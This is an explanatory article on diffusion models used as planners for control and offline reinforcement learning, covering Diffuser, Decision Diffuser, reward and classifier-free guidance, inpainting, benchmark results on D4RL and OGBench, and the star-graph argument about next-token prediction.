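# Diffusion models as planners: generating whole future trajectories, and where this fails

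## What is a diffusion planner?

A diffusion planner is a machine-learning model that chooses actions by generating a whole future trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. It starts with random numbers and turns them into a trajectory over many small steps. The agent then carries out the start of that trajectory. The method comes from image generation, where diffusion models turn noise into pictures. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) applied it to control problems in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. Researchers still use their system, Diffuser, as a baseline for later planners.

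### A ball in a maze

Suppose a ball has to cross a maze to reach a marked goal. At each step the ball has a *state*, here its position and velocity, and the agent controlling it picks an *action*, here a push in some direction. Each step also gives a *reward*, a number that might be 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers usually multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that reaching the goal sooner is worth more.

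A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions over time, and the *horizon* is the number of future steps a plan covers. If each state is a position and velocity described by four numbers, and each action is a push described by two, a plan with a horizon of 100 is a table with six rows and 100 columns. A diffusion planner generates the whole table, whereas a *dynamics model* predicts only the next state from the current state and action.

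Much of the work on diffusion planners is in *offline reinforcement learning*, which *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) defines as learning from a fixed set of recorded transitions with no further access to the environment. The agent therefore can't learn to cross the maze by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning also differs from imitation learning, which copies an expert, because maximising reward may mean departing from the recorded behaviour, as Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*. For example, the recordings might show a ball wandering between random spots, while the task calls for a route that none of them contains. If one recording runs from A to B and another from B to C, a learner could join them to get from A to C, which Fu and colleagues call *stitching*. But the learner's estimates can be badly wrong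 for states and actions that the recordings barely cover, and it can't correct them by testing them in the environment.

### Planning with a learned dynamics model

The older way to plan treats the problem as a search over action sequences. Write the true dynamics as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The planner looks for

$$a^*_{0:T} = \arg\max_{a_{0:T}} \sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t),$$

the actions whose rewards add up to the most. In the simplest version, random shooting, it draws many action sequences at random, works out where each one leads and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method repeats this, drawing each new batch close to the winners of the last. Both need $f$, which nobody hands to a robot, so a network learns an approximation from recorded transitions and the search uses the network in its place.

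This arrangement has two well-known weaknesses. One is that small errors add up. A model that misplaces the ball by one millimetre per step, always to the left, is 30 centimetres out after 300 steps. Real errors often grow faster than that, because each prediction starts from the previous mistake, and the model eventually has to predict from states unlike any in its training data. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) used simulated and real data and found that the system's own dynamics affected the size and shape of the error more than any other factor did. A horizon that is safe for one machine may therefore be far too long for another.

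The other weakness comes from the search. Suppose the recordings contain few collisions, and the learned model wrongly predicts that a ball hitting one corner at speed will pass through the wall. A search through thousands of action sequences will tend to choose that shortcut, because the model predicts it is the fastest route. High average accuracy helps little, since the search favors the errors that make a plan seem better than it is. Janner and colleagues compare such plans to adversarial examples, inputs tuned to make a network fail. The problem persists. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often two standard search methods produce such plans when they use publicly released world models. It runs each plan in a simulator and compares the measured cost with the cost the model predicted. Limiting the size of the actions removed only some of the bad plans.

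A dynamics model that feeds each prediction into the next is an example of *autoregressive* generation, in which a model produces a sequence in one fixed order, each element conditioned only on those before it:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

An autoregressive model, like most language models, generates a sequence one step at a time. It can take the goal of a maze as input, but when it produces the first move, it has not yet generated the moves between that one and the goal. A diffusion planner generates all the moves together, so the later part of a route can influence the first move. It also avoids passing errors from each step to the next, though generating the steps together does not guarantee that each one is physically possible from the one before.

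### Adding noise and taking it away

It is easy to corrupt data with noise, and a diffusion model learns to undo the corruption when it happens gradually. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed forward process that turns data into noise and a learned process that reverses this through the same intermediate stages.

For continuous data, such as positions and pushes, the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Let $x^0$ be a clean example, here the table of numbers for one recorded trajectory, and let $k$ be the noise level. (This $k$ has nothing to do with time in the maze, which is $t$; every column of the table gets noisier as $k$ rises.) The noisy version is

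$$x^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\, x^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k$ increases. Say $\bar\alpha_k = 0.64$, the true coordinate is 2.0 and the noise is 0.5. The noisy coordinate is then $0.8 \times 2.0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.9$. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy table and the noise level and has to guess the noise. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x^k, k) \rVert^2$. A correct guess of 0.5 gives back the original, since $(1.9 - 0.3)/0.8 = 2.0$.

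This simplified loss drops the weights that the underlying probability theory assigns to different noise levels. On a standard set of small images, Ho and colleagues found that the change improved the usual measure of image quality from 13.51 to 3.17, where lower is better. Diffuser trains on the same loss.

To generate a new sample, the procedure starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels. It cannot do this well in one step, because a very noisy sample could have come from many different trajectories, and a network trained on squared error outputs roughly their average. If half the recorded balls pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight into the pillar. So the sampler moves only a little way towards the estimate, adds a small amount of new noise and runs the network again. As the noise falls, the sample settles on one side. Ho and colleagues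 used 1,000 such steps, each with its own pass through the network, which is why diffusion planners are slow.

Gaussian noise makes little sense for symbols such as words or chess moves, or for a maze route written as a string of compass letters. There is no point halfway between N and E. *Masked diffusion* corrupts by hiding symbols instead. In the version that *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) sets out, training picks a number $u$ between 0 and 1 at random and hides each symbol independently with probability $u$. The network then predicts the hidden symbols from the visible ones, and its loss is

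$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{u}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{visible symbols},\, u)\right].$$

The factor $1/u$ makes up for the fact that a small $u$ leaves few hidden symbols to count.

The model starts with every symbol hidden and reveals them over several rounds, in no fixed order. If the string so far is "N N ? ? E", the model fills the gap using the letters on both sides. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes masking as the dominant choice for large discrete models and says it suits networks that use context from both directions. In the standard form of masking, a symbol stays fixed once the model has revealed it (*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). A wrong letter revealed early therefore stays wrong, and the rest of the route has to fit around it, whereas Gaussian diffusion can keep adjusting every number in the plan until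 the last step.

### Planners, policies and world models

People use diffusion models for control in several ways, which differ in what the model outputs. Their names are easy to mix up.

| | Generates | From | Who picks the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion planner | Future states, with or without actions | The current state, often a goal | The start of the plan |
| Diffusion policy | The next action or a short run of actions | The current observation | The model itself |
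| Diffusion world model | The next observation | Past observations and actions | A separate policy or planner |

In the maze, a planner produces a route. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of planner. Some generate states and actions together and execute the first action. Others generate only states, and an *inverse dynamics model* predicts the push that would move the ball from the first state to the second.

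A diffusion policy generates actions without predicting the states they lead to. The best-known example is the robot controller for handling objects in *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023). It deliberately leaves out future states because predicting them takes time and, according to the paper, makes the actions less accurate. The controller still outputs several actions at once. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a diffusion policy as generating a single action, yet lists this work as one. Whether a model generates future states is therefore a more reliable way to tell a planner from a policy than how many actions it produces.

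An and Zhou (2026) argue in *DPDP* that policies and planners have opposite weaknesses. A policy is usually trained alongside a *critic*, a learned estimate of future reward, so it favors valuable actions, but it doesn't lay out a route to a distant goal. A planner lays out the route, but it chooses the action for the first step by imitating the recorded data, even when several actions would reach the same next state and one of them is better. In their system, the planner proposes the next state, and the policy's preferences are used to choose among the actions that lead there. On two sets of maze tasks, the system beat both of its components on average, which is decent evidence that each lacked something the other had.

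A diffusion world model has a narrower task than a planner. It predicts what comes next, such as where the ball goes if the agent pushes left. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) presents DIAMOND, which generates the next frame of an Atari video game from recent frames and actions. A separate agent then learns to play inside the generated game, because DIAMOND itself does not evaluate which actions are good. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls prediction descriptive and the choice of actions normative, and warns that combining the two hides whether a failure came from wrong dynamics or from a wrong objective or search. A diffusion planner combines them by design, so when it sends the ball into a wall, it takes extra work to find out whether the model represented the wall incorrectly or something in the scoring pushed the route through it.

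### Acting on the start of the plan

The ball soon strays from any plan, for example by clipping a corner of the maze, and the later columns of the table then no longer match its position. Planners therefore use *receding-horizon control*, in which they generate a plan from the current state, execute only its beginning, observe where the ball is, and plan again from there. Diffuser executes one action before replanning. During each round of denoising, it keeps resetting the first state in the table to the observed one, so that every plan starts where the ball is.

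Replanning keeps errors late in a plan from doing direct harm, because a new plan replaces that part before the agent reaches it, but it doesn't fix a bad first action. How much of each plan to execute is a matter of judgement. Chi and colleagues use the same loop, with a policy that predicts more actions than the robot carries out before the next prediction. Carrying out more of them keeps the robot committed to one way of doing the task. With fewer, the robot can react sooner, but the model has to run more often, and a new plan may go left of an obstacle when the last one went right. Replanning also requires fast predictions. Chi and colleagues used 10 denoising steps instead of the 100 used in training, which cut the time for each prediction to a tenth of a second on an ordinary graphics card.

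### The two benchmarks

Most results on planning for simulated bodies come from two collections of recorded data, each with simulators for testing learners trained on that data.

The D4RL benchmark, by Fu and colleagues, includes Maze2D, which is more or less the ball in the maze. AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot that must also walk, and gives a reward only at the goal. In Kitchen, a robot arm has to bring several household objects into a target arrangement. Its "mixed" dataset contains no recording of the whole task, so the learner has to combine parts of different recordings. In the locomotion tasks, simple simulated bodies have to run or hop. Scores run roughly from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert, but the expert varies by task. In Maze2D, the expert is the hand-designed controller that collected the data while heading for other goals, so a planner can score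 above 100. Lu and colleagues report 203.6 for their planner on the large maze. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still call D4RL the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, although it depends on simulator software that nobody maintains any more.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) measures how often an agent reaches a goal state, averaged over five goals per task. It has 85 datasets across eight types of environment, and its longest maze routes take about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly 400 in D4RL's AntMaze. Fu and colleagues designed D4RL's Maze2D to test stitching, but Park and colleagues, citing later work, argue that D4RL's mazes do not really require it. OGBench's "stitch" datasets therefore contain only short trips of at most four maze cells, so a full route may require combining as many as eight of them. Park and colleagues tested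 six methods, none of which was a diffusion planner. With this data, no method got the four-legged robot through the largest maze more than 2 percent of the time. OGBench also has mazes with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, one of which is a dead end, to expose methods whose plans depend on a lucky outcome.

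## How does removing noise produce a plan?

A diffusion model trained on recorded trajectories generates more trajectories like them. In the maze, these are plausible paths that wander from one random spot to another. A planner needs a trajectory that starts where the ball is now and leads somewhere useful. Diffuser produces one by changing how it samples, without retraining the model. At every denoising step, it can overwrite parts of the trajectory with known values, such as the goal, and push the rest towards higher predicted reward.

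### The table and the network

Janner and colleagues write the table of states and actions for a trajectory $\tau$ as an array with one column for each time step, from 0 to $T$. Column $t$ holds the state $s_t$ with the action $a_t$ below it.

The network treats the actions as a few extra rows of the state. Training adds noise to the whole array to produce $\tau^k$ at noise level $k$. The network then learns to predict that noise, using the standard noise-prediction loss. This loss doesn't include reward, so the network learns only what recorded trajectories look like, and one trained network can serve several tasks in the same environment.

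Image diffusion models often use a U-Net, a network built from convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the picture. Diffuser's filters slide only along the time axis. Each filter combines a column with the columns just before and after it, so one denoising pass mostly makes each column consistent with those nearby. Repeated passes make the whole plan coherent. For example, if each pass lets a column depend on the ten columns on either side, the two ends of a 100-column plan can't affect each other in a single pass, but ten passes are enough to connect them. Janner and colleagues also attribute Diffuser's ability to join pieces of different recordings to these local corrections.

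The same filters work on an array of any width, so the width of the initial noise sets the horizon. Janner and colleagues used 32 columns for the running and hopping tasks, 128 for the smallest maze and 384 for the largest.

### Reweighting the trajectories

All of Diffuser's planning comes from one formula:

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p_\theta(\tau)\, h(\tau).$$

Here $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability the trained model gives to a trajectory $\tau$, and $h(\tau)$ measures how well the trajectory suits the task. The sign $\propto$ means the product still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. A route through a wall should have a low $p_\theta$, while a realistic route to the wrong corner has a low $h$. The same $p_\theta$ can be reused for a new task, with a new $h$.

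A random walk shows how $h$ can change the very first step. A point starts at $s_0 = 0$, and at each step it moves by a random amount drawn from $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With no other information, $s_1$ follows $N(0,1)$, so the first move is equally likely to go left or right. Now suppose the point must be at $s_3 = 3$. Two steps remain after $s_1$, and their variances add up to 2, so

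$$p(s_1 \mid s_0 = 0, s_3 = 3) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{s_1^2}{2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(3 - s_1)^2}{4}\right).$$

The first factor is the ordinary prediction of the next state. The second corresponds to $h$ and measures how likely a point at $s_1$ is to arrive at 3 in time. Their product is $\exp(-\tfrac{3}{4}(s_1 - 1)^2)$ times a constant, which is $N(1, 2/3)$. The average first step is 1 instead of 0, and the chance of a step to the left drops from 50 percent to about 11 percent.

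Janner and colleagues argue that while prediction is causal, because the past determines the present, decisions can be "anti-causal", because a choice now depends on where the agent wants to be later. They therefore generated every column at once.

### Fixing the goal by inpainting

In image editing, *inpainting* means filling in a missing patch so that it fits the surrounding picture. For a plan, the known parts are the current state and perhaps a goal state in the last column, and the model fills in the other columns. In the formula, $h$ is zero for every trajectory that does not pass through the known values.

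Diffuser runs an ordinary denoising step, writes the known values back into the array, and repeats this at every noise level. The columns beside the goal adjust to it, then the columns beside those, and so on through the plan.

This procedure only approximates the distribution in the formula. For the random walk, fixing $s_0$ and $s_3$ and filling in the rest should give first steps distributed as $N(1, 2/3)$, but this isn't guaranteed. Exact sampling would require integrating over every noisy sequence that could have ended at the known values, which nobody can compute for a realistic model. *Diffusion probabilistic modeling of protein backbones in 3D for the motif-scaffolding problem* (Trippe, Yim and colleagues, 2022) studies the same difficulty in protein design, where the model generates a structure to hold a fixed fragment of the protein. It analyses a version that adds noise to the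 fixed part before writing it back, to match the current noise level, and proves that this version has an error which no improvement to the network can remove. The error arises because each step updates the free part using the fixed part at its current noise level, without accounting for the cleaner version that comes next.

Trippe and colleagues corrected this by running many samples in parallel and favouring those most compatible with the next, less noisy version of the fixed part. The result becomes exact as the number of samples grows, if the diffusion model is exact. Diffuser inserts the clean value rather than a noisy one, so their proof doesn't transfer directly, but Diffuser has no guarantee of its own.

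*Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023) calls the replacement method a heuristic and warns that the filled-in region can be inconsistent with the observed one. *Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025) states that the method does not sample the target distribution "even approximately", but describes its results on images as satisfactory. Inconsistency is probably a more serious problem in plans than in images, because a mismatch that would be only a faint seam in a picture may be a move that the ball cannot make.

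### Guiding the plan towards reward

Inpainting works when the task is to reach a known state. It is no help when the task is to run as fast as possible. For such tasks Diffuser uses *control as inference*, an approach that turns rewards into probabilities. Each time step gets a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, which stands for "this step was optimal", with

$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t)).$$

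If $\exp(r(s_t, a_t))$ is the probability that step $t$ was optimal, rewards must be zero or less, because a probability can't exceed 1. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward ensures this without changing the ranking of plans of equal length. The probability that every step was optimal is the product of the probabilities for each step, so $h(\tau) = \exp\left(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\right)$.

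If two plans are equally likely under the model but have total rewards of −2 and −5, the sampler is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely to produce the better one. But if the worse plan were 100 times as common in the recordings, the sampler would produce it about five times as often as the better one. Sampling from this distribution therefore differs from searching for the plan with the highest reward. The term $p_\theta$ makes plans unlike anything in the data less likely, which gives some protection against the adversarial plans that a search through a learned dynamics model tends to find.

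To sample from the distribution, Diffuser trains another network, $\mathcal{J}$, which predicts the total reward of a trajectory from its noisy version. An ordinary denoising step draws the next array from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$. The guided step moves the mean first:

$$\tau^{k-1} \sim N\big(\mu + \lambda\, \Sigma\, \nabla \mathcal{J}(\mu),\; \Sigma\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{J}(\mu)$ gives the rate at which predicted reward would rise with each number in the array. The *guide scale* $\lambda$ sets how strongly the gradient shifts the mean. If one coordinate has a mean of 1.90, a variance of 0.25 and a gradient of 2, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the mean moves to 1.95. Near the end of sampling, when the variance might be 0.01, the same gradient moves the mean by only 0.002, so most of the steering happens while the plan is still rough.

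Researchers call this *classifier guidance* because image generators first did it with a classifier that recognised objects, such as dogs, in noisy pictures. Diffuser uses a reward predictor instead.

Guidance is also approximate. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that exact sampling is intractable and that the shifted mean is a good approximation only when the reward is smooth enough. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a more basic problem: the reward predictor learns the wrong quantity. A network trained on squared error learns the average reward of the clean plans that a noisy plan might turn into. If $R$ is the total reward of the clean plan $\tau^0$, with any scaling included, the two quantities are

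$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^0) \mid \tau^k\right]}_{\text{what the predictor learns}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{R(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^k\right]}_{\text{what exact guidance needs}}.$$

Suppose one noisy plan is equally likely to become a plan worth 0 or one worth 4, while another is certain to become a plan worth 2.5. The first has an average value of 2 but an exact value of about 3.3. The predictor scores the second plan higher, but exact guidance would favour the first, because later denoising steps can still steer it towards the outcome worth 4. The average and exact values agree only once the noise has gone.

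Lu, Chen and colleagues trained a guide with the correct target by comparing noisy samples with one another. Their system averaged 86.6 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, against 75.3 for Diffuser in the same table. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correct target, because their system is a diffusion policy and differs from Diffuser in other ways.

### When the push is too strong

Even exact guidance can lead somewhere bad. Let $x$ be some feature of a plan, such as average speed, measured so that the recorded plans follow $N(0,1)$. Let the reward be $ax$, where a larger $a$ means a stronger preference for speed. Then

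$$p(x)\,h(x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2}\right)\exp(ax) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-a)^2}{2}\right),$$

which is $N(a, 1)$. The whole distribution has moved by $a$ and kept its width. With $a = 1$, the typical plan is faster than about 84 percent of the recorded ones, which is roughly what a planner should want. With $a = 5$, the typical plan is faster than all but about one in 3.5 million. No realistic dataset contains such plans. Neither the diffusion model nor the reward predictor has had any training there, and the formula gives no warning of it.

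The formula rules out any trajectory with $p_\theta(\tau) = 0$, however large its reward. But a model built on Gaussian noise gives every trajectory some probability, even physically impossible ones, so a large enough reward can still make those likely.

People set the guide scale by trial and error. Janner and colleagues used 0.1 on every task except one hopping dataset, where they used 0.0001. They found that shorter horizons needed weaker guidance, such as a scale of 0.001 for a four-step horizon on one running task.

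### The planning loop

With these pieces in place, Diffuser's procedure for tasks with rewards is short:

1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Fill an array with random noise, one column for each step of the horizon.
3. Run the network on the array to get the mean $\mu$ of a slightly cleaner one.
4. Shift $\mu$ along the gradient of predicted reward, and draw the next array around the shifted mean.
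5. Overwrite the first state in the array with $s$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the noise level reaches zero.
7. Execute the first action in the array, then go back to step 1.

On the locomotion tasks, steps 3 to 5 run 20 times for each action. To reach a goal in a maze, Diffuser leaves out the reward gradient and, in step 5, overwrites the last state with the goal. Because of step 5, every plan involves some inpainting, including plans guided by reward.

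### What Diffuser achieved in 2022

Janner and colleagues compared Diffuser with *model-free* methods, which learn which actions are valuable without predicting future states. In the mazes, they also compared it with MPPI, a standard optimiser that tries many random variations of an action sequence and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. MPPI had the true dynamics of the maze, so it made no prediction errors.

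| Average score | Diffuser | Best model-free method | MPPI with true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, one fixed goal | 119.5 | 47.0 | 16.2 |
| Maze2D, a new goal each time | 129.4 | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| Block stacking | 54.4 | 8.1 | not tested |
| Locomotion | 77.5 | 77.6 | not tested |

Diffuser became known for its maze results. A maze gives no reward until the ball reaches the goal, which can take hundreds of steps, so random variations on an action sequence give MPPI very little information about which way to go. This is true even with a perfect model of the physics. Walls can add to the difficulty even when the optimiser is rewarded for approaching the goal. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) therefore uses mazes with L-shaped walls, where the direct line to the goal often runs into an obstacle. Diffuser had a large advantage in its maze tests because it was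 trained on long trips through the same maze. It also needed no retraining when the goal moved, while the best model-free method's score fell from 47.0 to 16.9.

Diffuser's maze score of 119.5 is good evidence that denoising can find a route through a maze, but not that Diffuser could follow the route by itself. *Diffusion Forcing* (2024), which presents a rival planner, points out that Diffuser's maze code ignored the generated actions and used a hand-written controller to steer the ball from one planned position to the next. When the ball followed the generated actions instead, performance fell dramatically, because those actions did not lead to the states planned alongside them. In these mazes Diffuser also followed its first plan to the end, without the replanning in step 7.

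The block-stacking test used a simulated robot arm and 10,000 demonstrations. One trained model handled three tasks: building a tower, building a tower in a given order, and rearranging blocks to match a pattern. Only $h$ changed between them. The model scored 54.4, where 100 means perfect execution. That is far from reliable, but the best rival scored zero on both tasks that specified an arrangement.

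On locomotion, Diffuser performed about as well as other methods. Its average score of 77.5 was slightly below the 78.9 of the Trajectory Transformer, an earlier autoregressive model that Janner had helped build, and well above the 51.9 of plain imitation. In *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, Janner (2023) later wrote that Diffuser plans better than the Trajectory Transformer but predicts less accurately. He explains that diffusion models put more weight on the broad shape of their data, while small details, such as a joint angle just before a foot touches the ground, can change everything that follows. That would fit the results, since crossing a maze depends mostly on the broad route, while running depends on precise timing.

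Janner and colleagues also used the trained Diffuser network as a dynamics model inside optimisers such as MPPI, but the combination did no better than random actions. They concluded that Diffuser's strength comes from merging the model with the planner and not from better prediction. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the paper gives the result in one sentence, without scores. A simpler explanation is that Diffuser learned which states and actions occur together in the recordings, while an optimiser needs predictions of what would happen after actions that aren't in them.

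Diffusion models and optimisers can still work together. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* combines a diffusion model of trajectories with the optimiser MPPI in its mazes. *Diffusion Model Predictive Control* goes back to separating the learned dynamics model from the search for actions, partly because this makes it easy to adapt to a new reward.

### Decision Diffuser

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Decision Diffuser, which changes this design by generating only states and using no separate reward predictor.

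Leaving out the actions addresses the mismatch between planned actions and planned states. An inverse dynamics model, here a small network trained on the same recordings, supplies each action instead:

$$a_t = f_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Ajay and colleagues argue that states suit diffusion better than actions do, because a robot's position changes smoothly while the torques at its joints can jump from one moment to the next. They tested this on a task in which a robot pushes a block to a target. When the actions were changes in the gripper's position, which are smooth, generating them directly succeeded 87.3 percent of the time, and inferring them from the generated states with inverse dynamics succeeded 87.8 percent of the time. When the actions were joint torques, the direct method's success rate fell to 71.8 percent, compared with 84.7 percent for inverse dynamics. This is a fairly clean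 test because only the kind of action changed.

The replacement for the reward predictor is *classifier-free guidance*, which also came from image generation. Each training trajectory carries a label $y$, such as the total reward it earned, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network receives the label as an extra input, except that training replaces it with a blank, $\varnothing$, a quarter of the time. The network thus learns to denoise both with and without the label. At planning time, Decision Diffuser runs it both ways on the array of states $x^k$ and combines the two guesses:

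$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x^k, \varnothing, k) + \omega\big(\epsilon_\theta(x^k, y, k) - \epsilon_\theta(x^k, \varnothing, k)\big).$$

To get a good plan, the planner sets the label to $y = 1$, the highest return in the scaled data. The weight $\omega$ controls how much the label changes the network's guess. With $\omega = 0$ the label has no effect, and with $\omega = 1$ the result is the guess made with the label. Ajay and colleagues used values from 1.2 to 1.8, which exaggerate the label's influence. For example, if the guess for some number is 0.5 without the label and 0.3 with it, then $\omega = 1.5$ gives $0.5 + 1.5 \times (-0.2) = 0.2$.

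The formula works because a diffusion model's guess at the noise points away from more probable data. In symbols, it is proportional to $-\nabla \log p(x^k)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x^k) = \nabla \log p(x^k \mid y) - \nabla \log p(x^k),$$

so the difference between the two guesses does the job of a classifier's gradient, although nobody has trained a classifier. This is again a case of $p(\tau)h(\tau)$, now with $h(\tau) = p(y \mid \tau)^\omega$. It is also approximate when $\omega$ is not 1, because raising a probability to a power at each noise level is not the same as doing so once for the clean plan.

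Ajay and colleagues consider the two kinds of guidance equivalent in theory, but they expect classifier-free guidance to work better in practice. A reward predictor trained on a fixed dataset can score unfamiliar actions too highly, and its gradient then pulls the plan towards them. Ajay and colleagues tested the changes separately on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The "medium" data comes from a mediocre policy, "medium-expert" adds recordings of an expert, and "medium-replay" comes from many mediocre policies.

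| Hopper dataset | Diffuser | States and actions, classifier-free guidance | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 111.3 | 111.8 |
| Medium | 58.5 | 66.3 | 79.3 |
| Medium-replay | 96.8 | 76.5 | 100 |

Changing the guidance raised scores on two datasets but lowered the score by 20 points on the third. Adding inverse dynamics gave the best score on all three, so these tests support inverse dynamics more clearly than the new guidance. The size of the gain over Diffuser is less certain, because Janner and colleagues had reported 74.3 for Diffuser on the medium dataset, which would make the improvement there 5 points instead of 21.

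Decision Diffuser also adds less random noise than usual at each denoising step, which makes typical plans more likely. On the medium-expert data, halving the variance of this noise gave a score of 111.8, compared with 107.1 at full variance and 104.3 with no noise.

Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 across the locomotion tasks, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser and 78.9 for the best other method. In Kitchen, it averaged 61, compared with 51.2 for the best other method. Computing each action took 1.26 seconds with the full 100 denoising steps, but reusing the previous plan reduced that time considerably.

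Decision Diffuser did poorly on AntMaze, where Lu and colleagues list its average score as 3.0 in their 2025 comparison of many of these design choices. This is probably because asking for a high return works best when the data contains examples of it. Janner's thesis attributes the failure of the Decision Transformer, an autoregressive model that also takes the desired return as input, to the lack of complete demonstrations of the task in the AntMaze data.

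### Combining constraints and skills

The label need not be a return. It can be a constraint, such as "block A is above block B", or a skill, such as a particular way of running. Decision Diffuser can also follow several labels at once by adding up their effects:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x^k, \varnothing, k) + \omega \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\epsilon_\theta(x^k, y^i, k) - \epsilon_\theta(x^k, \varnothing, k)\big).$$

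The sum follows from Bayes' rule if the labels are independent of each other once the trajectory is known. Ajay and colleagues found that this condition need not hold strictly.

In the simplest experiment, some recorded trajectories end inside a circle of radius 1 and others end outside a circle of radius 0.7, but no label specifies both conditions. When given the two labels together, the model produced trajectories that ended in the ring between the circles 91.3 percent of the time. In block stacking, every demonstration had a single constraint, but the model satisfied combinations of constraints 63.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than it satisfied single constraints (60.4 percent). Diffuser satisfied single constraints 52.3 percent of the time.

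The test with running styles is harder to interpret. Ajay and colleagues trained the model on separate recordings of a four-legged robot bounding, pacing and trotting, then gave it the labels for bounding and pacing together. A classifier identified the resulting motion as bounding 60.1 percent of the time and pacing 38.5 percent. The robot combined the two styles more by switching between them than by blending them into a new one. Even this required adding the network's guesses for the two labels. When Ajay and colleagues instead added the labels themselves and ran the network once on the sum, the robot produced no recognisable gait, because that input had never occurred in training.

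Subtracting a label's effect gives "not", so the model can also avoid a constraint or skill. It cannot directly express "or", which requires the probability of a trajectory under each label as well as its gradient. Sampling also doesn't include a check that the labels are compatible, so if no trajectory can satisfy all of them, the sampler still returns a trajectory with incoherent motion.

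## Why can access to future steps help a model choose the next one?

A left-to-right model can, in principle, plan as well as any other. The chain rule of probability splits every distribution over sequences into a product of next-step probabilities, so for any distribution there is an autoregressive model that matches it exactly. In the random walk that had to reach 3, for example, the correct first step follows $N(1, 2/3)$, and a network that takes the start and the goal as input could output that distribution. The difficulty is in learning and computing it, because the first step depends on later ones, which the network has to work out internally before generating any of them.

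In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) worry that training may never produce an accurate next-step predictor. They accept the chain-rule argument, and they are less concerned about the familiar problem of small errors adding up, since a program that checks the output and backtracks might repair those mistakes.

### A graph with three arms

To show how this could happen, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle called the star graph. Several arms lead out from a central node, and every node has a random number. The model receives the links in shuffled order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the route between them. Here is a graph with three arms, where the centre is 12 and the goal is 22:

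17→22, 12→9, 31→8, 12→40, 5→31, 26→3, 12→5, 40→17, 9→26

The answer is 12, 40, 17, 22. Links from 12 lead to 9, 40 and 5, and you can't tell from these links alone which one leads to 22, so a guess is right one time in three. To do better, the model has to find the link that ends in 22, which starts at 17, then the link that ends in 17, which starts at 40, and then check that 40 is linked to 12, all before it writes its first move. Writing the route backward needs the same lookups, but the model can do them one at a time, because each one starts from the node it has just written.

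The usual training method, *teacher forcing*, makes the forward version harder. It trains a left-to-right model on correct prefixes, so when the model learns to predict the third node, it is given the true first two, even if it would have written different ones. Once it has 40, it can find 17 by looking up the link that starts at 40, and it can find every later node the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

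The model soon predicts all the later nodes this way, so they no longer teach it how to trace an arm back from the goal. Only the first choice still requires tracing, and it gives the model very little to learn from. If the model has to chain four lookups, with ten candidate operations for each, there are 10,000 combinations. A combination with one wrong operation does no better than guessing, so the model's predictions don't improve until all four are right. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning time grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

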